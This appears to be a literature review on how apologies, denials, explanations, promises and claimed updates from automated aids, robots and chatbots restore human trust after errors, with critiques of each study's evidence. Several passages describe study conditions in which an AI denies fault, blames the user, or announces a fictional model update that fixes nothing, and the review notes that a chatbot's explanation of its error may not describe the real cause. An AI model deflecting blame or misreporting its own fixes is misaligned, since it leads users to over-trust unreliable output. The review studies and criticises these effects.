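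Saying nothing is a risky compromise between apology and denial. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested *reticence*, in which the accused neither confirms nor denies the charge, in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. Reticence did not clear the accused of dishonesty, as a denial might, or signal improvement after a competence violation, as an apology would.

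Other research on people does not fit the pattern. Zhang cites a 2009 study of eBay buyers who found a plain apology more believable than a denial after both kinds of violation, and a 2015 study of privacy breaches in which apology was better than denial for every kind. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people about an organisation's ethical failure, suggests why results might vary. People found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal, which helped to restore trust, but the apology also had a drawback that the other two responses avoided. Small differences in a story could change which effect is larger.

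### A taxi aid that said sorry

Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, tested whether the pattern holds for a machine. Quinn recruited 74 students and included 65 in the main analysis. The students played taxi drivers who had ten seconds to choose each customer, with help from an automated aid called TED. Each student completed two blocks of 200 trials. The aid failed on 40 trials in each block (80 per cent reliability), and the student lost the fare each time.

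In one block, the aid's messages described failures of competence, such as not detecting a traffic jam. In the other, they described what Quinn calls integrity failures, in which the aid had given the fare to another driver, for instance to improve the company's reputation. The aid always apologised to some students and always told the others that it was not at fault. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at the end of each block.

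| | After competence failures | After integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| Aid apologised | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Aid denied fault | 66.8 | 71.2 |

Students trusted the apologetic aid significantly more after competence failures than after integrity failures (p = 0.002). They trusted the aid that denied fault more after integrity failures, but this difference was not significant. Quinn concludes that people react to apologies from machines as they do to apologies from humans, but that this is not fully true of denials.

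To choose between an apology and a denial after a given failure, a designer would need to compare the numbers down each column, but Quinn does not report those comparisons. Apologies and denials differ by only 3 points after competence failures. The difference of nearly 10 points after integrity failures is in the direction Kim and colleagues would predict, but a rough calculation from the averages and their spread puts it just short of significance (p ≈ 0.08).

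Quinn also asked the first 20 students to rate, on seven-point scales, how far the errors were due to themselves, the aid and the situation. Those who heard denials blamed the situation more (5.4 against 4.0, p = 0.04), but did not blame the aid significantly less. The denials therefore seem to have drawn attention to the situation without reducing blame on the aid, although with so few people the study could easily have missed a reduction.

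The comparison with humans is less direct for two reasons. The same 20 students gave the aid similar integrity ratings after both kinds of failure, so they may not have seen the "integrity" failures as dishonest. The aid's denials also differed from those of the job candidates, because the aid never said that the failure had not happened. Its messages attributed the failure to another cause, such as an unpredictable collision or a company rule, so in the terms of the 2006 study they were excuses without apologies.

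According to Quinn, the apologies had this result because apologising for a deliberate act confirms that it was deliberate and suggests that it will happen again. In this experiment the act was repeated up to 40 times in a block, and students may have stopped believing the apologies because of the repetition alone.

### An error or a choice

Quinn's aid gave fares away for the company's benefit. Many real decisions instead trade one of the user's goals against another. A navigation system may send a driver down an icy road because it is the fastest way to the hospital. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared people's reactions to harm from a choice like this and harm from a mistake.

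In the experiment, 44 students went on two virtual military missions. A partner led the way and warned them of explosives. The partner was a soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half, though a researcher controlled both. During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. After one explosion, the partner said it had failed to give correct advice because its sensor was too weak. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both messages acknowledged that the student had been in danger.

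Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

| Account and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
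| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all rose significantly after the partner admitted an error, and benevolence and integrity almost returned to their starting levels. After the partner described a choice, only the ability rating recovered, and the benevolence rating fell further. Tomlinson and Mayer's account predicts this, since the partner could control its choice of route but not the strength of its sensor. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot, although with 22 students in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference.

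The recovery in perceived ability is harder to explain. Kox and colleagues had expected the error message to do little for it, because the sensor would be just as weak on the next stretch of road. The words "I failed to advise you correctly" may have worked as an apology. Alternatively, students may not have counted the sensor as part of the robot. One wrote, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." People who think this way can blame the sensor and still regard the robot as competent.

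A third possibility is that the messages did not cause the recovery in perceived ability. The recovery was similar in size after both messages, and every group received one, so a few more minutes of walking without another explosion might have had the same effect. This objection does not apply to perceived benevolence, which rose after one message and fell after the other.

The choice also made the partner less likeable, but students were not significantly less willing to take the same partner on another mission. Some may have thought it reasonable for a partner to put speed first on a military mission, even if they did not feel looked after.

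### Whether the message changes the assigned cause

If a repair message works by changing what people think caused an error, people who hear different messages should attribute the error to different causes. Two studies measured these attributions with scales based on Weiner's dimensions, and their results seem to conflict.

Harris (2023), in *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, had about 105 people read about a student project with an AI teammate called Vero. Vero handed in its own version of the work instead of the one the group had agreed on, and the group got a B. In some versions of the story Vero did this because it lacked the necessary programming knowledge, and in others it did so on purpose. Vero then either denied wrongdoing or apologised, accepting full responsibility and promising not to do it again. People who read the apology saw the cause as more temporary than people who read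 the denial. The effect was small, explaining about 5 per cent of the variation, and was clear only when the cause was lack of knowledge. (Harris describes the direction of the scale inconsistently, but this reading fits the wording of its questions.) A follow-up with real teams was too small to be conclusive.

Zhang found no such effect. 291 students watched videos of the humanoid robot Nao answering questions about a prescription. The robot gave a partly wrong answer, gave an irrelevant one or failed to answer. It then blamed itself and apologised, apologised but blamed something else, denied fault, or made no attempt at repair. Each student watched three videos, which gave 743 usable sets of ratings. Compared with no attempt at repair, neither kind of apology made the cause of the error seem less stable or less controllable, and denial did not make it seem more external.

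The two results are compatible because Harris compared apology with denial, while Zhang compared each with no response. A denial could make a fault seem more lasting than people already thought it was, even if an apology did not make it seem more temporary.

Zhang found that people trusted the robot more if they thought the cause of its failure was unstable, but did not find that the message changed what people thought about the cause. The link between perceived cause and trust is also only a correlation, and people who already liked the robot may have been readier to see its failure as a one-off.

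The robot's responses had some effect on trust all the same.

| Robot's response | Trust in its competence (1 to 11) | Trust in its integrity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Apologised and blamed itself | 7.69 | 4.71 |
| Apologised and blamed something else | 7.60 | 4.53 |
| Made no attempt at repair | 7.56 | 4.64 |
| Denied fault | 7.27 | 4.25 |

Trust did not differ significantly between the two apologies, so Zhang did not find the advantage of accepting blame that Kim and colleagues had found for competence violations by humans. Denial was significantly worse than no response for trust in the robot's integrity, but not for trust in its competence. Average trust after the apologies was close to the average after no response, so apologies seem better than denials here mainly because denials reduced trust.

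This fits the earlier calculation. Viewers had watched the robot make an error, and the person in the video pointed it out at once. A denial could not create doubt about what had happened, and gave viewers a new reason to think the robot dishonest. The job candidates, in contrast, denied something that nobody had seen.

### Blaming the user

"External" can mean the weather, another company or the person complaining, and people are unlikely to react to these in the same way. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, the external cause was the user. In the study, 512 people in China saw a conversation in which an AI doctor gave advice about fish oil that conflicted with what they already knew. The AI doctor then said either that it had retrieved inaccurate information or that the user had not told it enough. It also offered either factual advice or warm reassurance, and it appeared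 either in an ordinary chat window or as a humanlike doctor.

The messages affected what people said about the cause. On a seven-point scale, agreement that inaccurate information was to blame averaged 6.3 when the AI had said so and 3.5 when it had blamed the user. However, the question repeated the AI's explanation almost word for word, so some people may have been reporting what they had read instead of what they believed.

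Trust averaged 5.35 out of 7 at the start, 3.19 after the bad advice and 3.88 after the AI's response. After the response, trust was slightly higher when the AI blamed itself (3.99) than when it did not (3.77), but the difference depended on how the AI looked.

| Cause the AI gave | Ordinary chat window | Humanlike doctor |
|---|---|---|
| It had retrieved inaccurate information | 3.96 | 4.01 |
| The user had given too little information | 3.49 | 4.06 |

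The paper concludes that a humanlike AI doctor does better to blame an external cause, but the table does not support this, since the difference for the humanlike doctor is only 0.05 points. In the table, blaming the user did harm in the ordinary chat window and made almost no difference when the AI looked human.

Tone mattered in a similar way. The highest and lowest of the eight trust averages both came from versions that blamed the user. The highest, 4.38, was for a humanlike doctor that gave warm reassurance, and the lowest, 3.36, was for a plain chat window that gave factual advice. A patient may hear the first as a doctor gently asking for more details, and the second as a program refusing to take responsibility for its output.

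Kim and Song found nearly the reverse in another experiment, according to *Who's Sorry Now*. Humanlike agents restored trust better by blaming themselves, while machinelike agents did better by blaming something external, which in this study was the environment. A plain program may lose little trust by blaming a poor internet connection, because users know that connections fail and the excuse does not blame them. This could explain why the plain program did badly in one experiment and well in the other, but nobody has tested it by having the same agent blame the user in one version and the environment in another.

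### Which apologies people prefer from a chatbot

What people want from an apology may depend on the mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. A *rote* apology was just "I'm sorry" followed by the corrected answer. An *explanatory* one added the cause of the error, and an *empathic* one added its effect on the user. All three gave the same corrected answer.

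| Chatbot's mistake | What people preferred |
|---|---|
| Got a booking time wrong | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Invented a research paper | No clear preference |
| Suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving | Empathic; the other two did not differ significantly |

Across the three mistakes combined, people preferred explanatory apologies. About half of those who chose one said they valued the explanation, but about 12 per cent of those who rejected one said it made excuses or shifted the blame. For example, when the chatbot explained that its career advice reflected stereotypes in its training data, some people thought it was justifying the sexism or blaming someone else. Training data is arguably as much a part of a language model as upbringing is of a person, but people also tend to dislike it when someone blames a rude remark on their upbringing.

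The booking error is close to a competence violation, and the biased advice is closer to an integrity violation because it raises the question of whether the chatbot treats people fairly. The preferences therefore resemble the human findings in that the best response depends on the kind of failure. They differ in that the study included no denials, and people wanted a fuller acknowledgement of harm after the more moral failure.

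The study also did not measure trust after each apology, so it doesn't show whether the apologies people preferred made them trust the chatbot more. It did ask people, for each kind of mistake, whether they would trust the chatbot to get its next answer right. They were more willing to do so after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented paper. No single apology suited the invented paper, perhaps because it can look like either ignorance or lying to a user.

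The choices depended partly on personal taste. People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, and people who wanted to understand and control chatbots were more likely to choose explanatory ones. Others disliked machines displaying any feeling. Of those who chose a rote apology, 61 per cent gave its brevity as a reason.

### Measuring recovery

To show that an apology repairs trust, a study must measure how far trust had fallen before the apology. It also needs a group that hears no apology, since trust may recover without one. Few of these experiments include both the measurement and the group.

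| Study | Measured trust between the error and the response? | Included a group with no response? |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn, taxi aid | No | No |
| Zhang, prescription robot | No | Yes |
| AI doctors | Yes | No |
| Kox and colleagues, error or choice | Yes | No |

Quinn's experiment can therefore show that apologies worked better after one kind of failure than another, but not that they helped after either. Quinn writes that apologies damaged trust after integrity failures, but trust might have been just as low, or lower, if the aid had said nothing. In the AI doctor study, trust rose after the AI responded, but the response also contained new advice or reassurance, which could have caused the rise.

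Two earlier experiments, reported in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), meet both conditions. One had 64 civilian participants and the other had 65 military participants. They watched videos of someone searching abandoned buildings with a small drone that scouted ahead for danger. Halfway through each search, the drone gave wrong advice. For about half of the participants it then expressed regret and explained the error, and for the rest it said nothing. Participants rated their trust before the error, after it and again after the apology or silence.

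Among the civilians, trust recovered significantly more if the drone apologised. This is better evidence for apology than any of the four studies in the table provides, and it concerns a failure of competence, after which an apology should help, judging by the human research. Among the military participants, the apology made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that organisational culture matters, and people trained to judge equipment by whether it works might well be unmoved by its apology. But a significant effect in one experiment and not in the other is weak evidence that the two groups differ. The drone's apology also combined regret with an explanation, so the civilians may have responded to either.

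## Explanations of the cause, and whether repaired trust lasts and is deserved

An explanation can restore trust without an apology. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which Cameron University students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of Fort Sill, a US Army post, contained a camouflaged soldier.

At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. Students with an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

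Restoring trust with such an explanation can help or harm the user, depending on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a student working alone judges 75 slides in 100 correctly. An explanation that keeps her from giving up on the aid could gain her 15 correct answers if the aid is right on 90, but lose her 15 if it is right on only 60. The explanation "Shadows under trees can look like people" may be true of both aids, so it does not help her tell which one she has.

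Explanations may work because of discounting. A student who knows about the shadows can blame them, rather than a broken aid, when the aid reports a soldier where there is only a tree. But whatever the cause of its errors, an aid that fails on 40 slides in 100 is still a poor aid for these slides.

### Predicting the next error or excusing the last one

The remark about shadows could reassure the student and also help her decide when to rely on the aid. She can check its verdict herself on slides with trees and accept it on slides of open ground, which would make her trust more specific in Lee and See's sense. The aid's maker could instead have told her that camouflage is difficult and even good systems make mistakes. That may also be true, and it may make her more forgiving, but she wouldn't know which slides to check.

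Both explanations might raise her trust by the same amount, so researchers cannot distinguish them with a trust questionnaire. A better study would use an aid that fails mostly on slides with trees. One group would hear the remark about shadows, another would hear that the task is hard, and a third would hear nothing. People who use the remark about shadows to predict errors should follow the aid less than the uninformed group on slides with trees, and at least as much on open ground. People who treat the remark as an excuse should follow the aid more than the uninformed group on both kinds of slide. The researchers could also give the remark to people whose aid fails at random. If they also follow the aid more, almost any reason may be enough to reassure them.

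*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports two experiments in which an aid advised people on collision problems. In one, people followed the aid more and performed better when the instructions described which features of the task it used to make its recommendations. In the other, adding a confidence estimate to each recommendation brought no benefit. This is surprising, because a confidence estimate is about the most direct way to tell people when an aid is likely to be wrong. People may not have known how much to believe the estimates.

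If an aid is good, people can improve their results just by following it more often, so the better performance in the first of these experiments does not show that they had learned when to doubt it. In the experiment with confidence estimates, people followed the aid less on harder problems, where they presumably needed it most. They also trusted it less on those problems and thought it less reliable, as they would if they assumed that problems hard for people are also hard for machines. Trust and compliance were only weakly correlated in both experiments, so a rise in stated trust is a poor guide to whether people will follow the aid more.

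People may also treat a warning about future errors as an excuse. This could be why students in the virtual mission run by Kox and colleagues rated the partner's ability higher after it blamed a weak sensor.

### Careful thought and quick reactions

How well an explanation works may depend on how much thought people give it. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, treat every repair message as an attempt at persuasion. They apply Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 theory that persuasion can take two routes. On the *central route*, people think carefully about the content of a message. This requires real information about the error and a listener who wants to understand it and has attention to spare. On the *peripheral route*, people react to something simpler, such as an apologetic tone.

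The wording of a message does not determine which route people take. A pilot who gets a detailed explanation while dealing with an alarm may notice only that it sounded competent. Pak and Rovira also describe a driver whose self-driving car swerves and then apologises without giving a reason. If the driver can see that the car was avoiding a pothole, he can work out the reason himself. Pak and Rovira expect this to be rare, because it takes motivation, ability and a clear view of the road.

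They make different predictions for the two routes.

| | Central route (such as a detailed explanation) | Peripheral route (such as a plain apology) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy workload | Makes this route less likely | Makes little difference |
| Repeating the message | Strengthens the repair | Weakens the repair |
| Passing time | The repair lasts | The repair fades |
| Another error | Trust falls a little | Trust falls sharply |

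The prediction about workload fits Gilbert and colleagues' finding that busy observers make little allowance for a person's circumstances. A busy operator might likewise read that a sensor was dirty and still conclude that the robot is useless. Pak and Rovira also expect people who reason well, or who enjoy thinking hard, to take the central route more often.

Pak and Rovira use the model to reinterpret earlier experiments. In a 2015 study by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, a robot guided people out of a virtual building in an emergency. Its apologies and promises repaired trust only if it delayed them. Pak and Rovira suggest that early apologies may have worked too, but that their effect had more time to fade before the researchers measured trust at the end. Researchers could check this by also measuring trust straight after an early apology.

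The model can fit almost any past result, though. Pak and Rovira discuss one study in which a detailed explanation restored trust in a robot (Lyons, Hamdan and Vo, 2023) and another in which a plain apology restored trust in a self-driving car but an explanation did not (Kohn and colleagues, 2018). Pak and Rovira classed the car's explanation as high in information, but then suggested that it may have failed because it lacked substantive detail. They call their conclusions about past studies "highly speculative" and offer the predictions as a guide for new studies.

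The first test of the workload prediction came in 2024. People did several tasks at once with automation that used either a central or a peripheral repair. The peripheral repair worked about equally well at both levels of workload, as the model predicts, although finding no difference is weak support. The two repairs also did not differ significantly immediately after the automation failed. This is only weak evidence against the model, which predicts that any difference will emerge later, when the effect of the peripheral repair has faded. To test that, researchers would have to measure trust again after an hour or a day.

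### A robot that keeps apologising

If an apology works at first, it may work less well the third time. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, had 100 people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes, and people checked the serial number on each. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each error, the robot did one of five things, depending on the group:

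- It apologised for getting the wrong box.
- It denied the error, saying "something else must have gone wrong".
- It "explained" the error by saying "I see, that was the wrong serial number".
- It promised to do better next time.
- It said nothing.

The robot's response made no significant difference to how far trust fell after the first error (p = 0.06), the second (p = 0.30) or the third (p = 0.77). With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also cannot test Pak and Rovira's prediction that a good explanation becomes more effective with repetition, because the robot's "explanation" only named the error, so people still did not know why it had picked the wrong box or when it would do so again.

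Before the task, participants answered questions about their attitude to robots, such as whether they would enjoy working with one. After the second error, the robot's promise limited the loss of trust more for people with a positive attitude than for others. The link between attitude and loss of trust was significantly stronger for promises than for denials (p = 0.02) or silence (p = 0.049). Attitude made no such difference after the first or third error.

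Esterwood and Robert explain this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the evidence. They think a promise lets someone who likes robots keep their good opinion of this one. They suggest the effect appeared only after the second error because people were still deciding how much to trust the robot after the first and were revising their opinion after the third. They did not measure dissonance, though. They had also expected people who like robots to respond better to explanations, but found no sign of this. Since the pattern appeared after only one of three errors and in small groups, it should be replicated before anyone uses it to design robots.

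This pattern, if real, is a little worrying, because the people who are easiest to win back may also be the most likely to trust a faulty robot too much. By the second error, the robot had already broken its promise once, so people who believed it again because they liked robots were relying more on their general attitude than on its record. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) similarly reports that people who were generally more trusting were more receptive to a robot's apologies.

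*Three Strikes and you are out!*, by Esterwood and Robert (2023), tested the same four kinds of message after repeated errors and measured how people saw the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. According to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news item about the study, 240 people took part and the robot made three mistakes. None of the messages fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence but not its perceived ability or integrity, and denials were the least effective throughout.

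This pattern is fairly sensible, because an apology can suggest goodwill but is no evidence that the robot has learned to find the right box. Robots that promise to improve and then fail again also give people a reason to doubt their promises.

The university's news item treats the incomplete recovery of trust as a problem, because people may avoid a robot that could have improved. But if a robot keeps making errors, full recovery would be a mistake. Suppose someone expects the warehouse robot to be right 90 per cent of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it get nine out of ten boxes right. If it then makes three errors in ten more boxes, the total is 16 right out of 20, so they should expect 80 per cent. A message that raised their expectation back to 90 per cent would leave them overconfident.

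Trust in robots may be hard to restore even after fewer errors. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies, all of which included a no-repair condition. The meta-analysis found that regaining trust is difficult and that apologies do not always help.

Compensating people for an error may work better than talking about it. In an online experiment reported in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let people down, and compensation was the most effective response, raising both trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation does not make the next error less likely, but it can reduce the harm. A customer whose courier refunds every lost parcel can reasonably keep using the courier without expecting fewer losses. She has become too trusting if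 the refunds also lead her to think that her parcels are less likely to go missing.

Participants in the first warehouse experiment finished in 15 to 25 minutes, so their ratings cannot show whether repaired trust would last until the next shift, let alone whether the effect of an explanation lasts longer than that of an apology. Researchers could test this directly by bringing people back a week later, asking them what had gone wrong and seeing how they respond to a new error.

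### When people cannot check the answer

People often consult AI about things they don't know, so they may be unable to check its answers the way warehouse workers can compare two serial numbers. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) studied how trust recovers in this situation. The researchers asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had labelled images correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some images were familiar, such as rectangles and cats, and others were not, such as markhors (a kind of wild goat) and invented shapes with names like "Pyrangle".

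The AI was right on 80 per cent of the first ten images, 20 per cent of the next ten and 80 per cent of the last ten. Before the last ten, it either apologised, denied fault, promised to improve, announced that its model had been updated or said nothing. People were never told which of its answers were right, though they could usually tell for the familiar images.

They used the familiar images to judge the AI on the unfamiliar ones. If it had just labelled a familiar image correctly, the odds that people would accept its next label for an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. This shortcut is reasonable if the AI is about as good at markhors as at cats, but it can mislead people if the AI's abilities are uneven. Pareek and colleagues warn that it can produce unwarranted trust or distrust.

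The shortcut did not lead to good decisions overall. People judged the labels on unfamiliar images correctly only about half the time, no better than chance. If the AI was as accurate on these images as on the familiar ones, people would have been right 60 per cent of the time by accepting every label. The figure of about half is an average across all three stages and all five groups, so it does not show whether any of the messages improved decisions.

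The messages did affect stated trust. On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals when the AI became inaccurate. After the last ten images in both tasks, people who had been told about a model update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had been told nothing, and their trust rose above its starting level. Trust was about 0.6 points higher after an apology than after a denial, and about 0.3 points higher than after no message, though the latter difference was not significant.

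Attribution theory explains well why the update worked. If the old model caused the errors and the AI no longer uses it, the cause is gone. A promise also suggests that things will improve, but Pareek and colleagues report that people doubted whether an AI could make one. The AI improved equally in every group, so the extra trust came from the announcement, or perhaps from the six-second wait the researchers added to make the update seem real.

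The "update" was fictional, but people could not have known this. Someone who believed that the faulty model had been replaced could reasonably ignore its ten bad results and trust the AI as much as at the beginning, since it was again right 80 per cent of the time. To trust it more, they would need a reason to think the new model was better than the original, and its results on the last ten images did not provide one.

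The experiment also does not test the most important case, an announced update that fixes nothing. Researchers could add a group whose AI stays at 20 per cent accuracy after the announcement. If people soon lose trust again because the AI keeps mislabelling cats, the announcement does little harm. It is more dangerous if they keep trusting the AI's labels, especially for animals they do not recognise.

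### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Peters and Scharlau argue that when AI systems can err, people's ability to distrust wrong advice deserves as much study as their trust. They built two image-classification tasks with mock AI advice to study this. Researchers can apply the same idea to trust repair by counting how many of the AI's right and wrong answers people accept after an explanation.

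The made-up figures below compare two AI systems, one that is right on 80 questions in 100 and one that is right on 40. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| What people heard after an error | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions with the 80% system | Good decisions with the 40% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 60 | 60 |
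| An explanation that only excuses the error | 90% | 80% | 76 | 48 |
| An explanation that helps predict errors | 85% | 20% | 84 | 82 |

The excuse makes people accept more of the system's answers, both right and wrong. This improves their decisions when the system is right 80 per cent of the time, because most of the answers they accept are right, but worsens them when it is right 40 per cent of the time. Researchers who tested only a reliable system would conclude that the excuse had improved people's decisions. The predictive explanation improves decisions with both systems, although people who hear it accept slightly fewer right answers than people who hear the excuse.

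A researcher who measures only overall reliance can also miss the benefit of the predictive explanation and rank the excuse as the best repair. With the 80 per cent system, people accept 88 answers in 100 if they hear the excuse, 72 if they hear the predictive explanation and 56 if they hear nothing.

This distinction matters especially for language models, because they can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. If a user asks a chatbot why it gave the wrong date for a treaty, it may reply that it confused two treaties with similar names. The chatbot generated this explanation the same way it generated the wrong date, so the explanation may not describe the actual cause of the error. Even a correct explanation helps with the next question only if the user can recognise other treaties that the chatbot might confuse.

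An explanation is more useful when users can check it. If the chatbot quotes the line of the treaty that gives the date, the user can look it up and reject the answer if the actual line is different. If it states that it cannot see documents from an earlier session, the user knows to upload them again. Researchers could test whether such explanations deserve the trust they restore by giving everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers, varying only the explanation, and returning a week later with new questions and no explanations. People who had learned where the chatbot fails should still reject more of its wrong answers than people who had only felt reassured.
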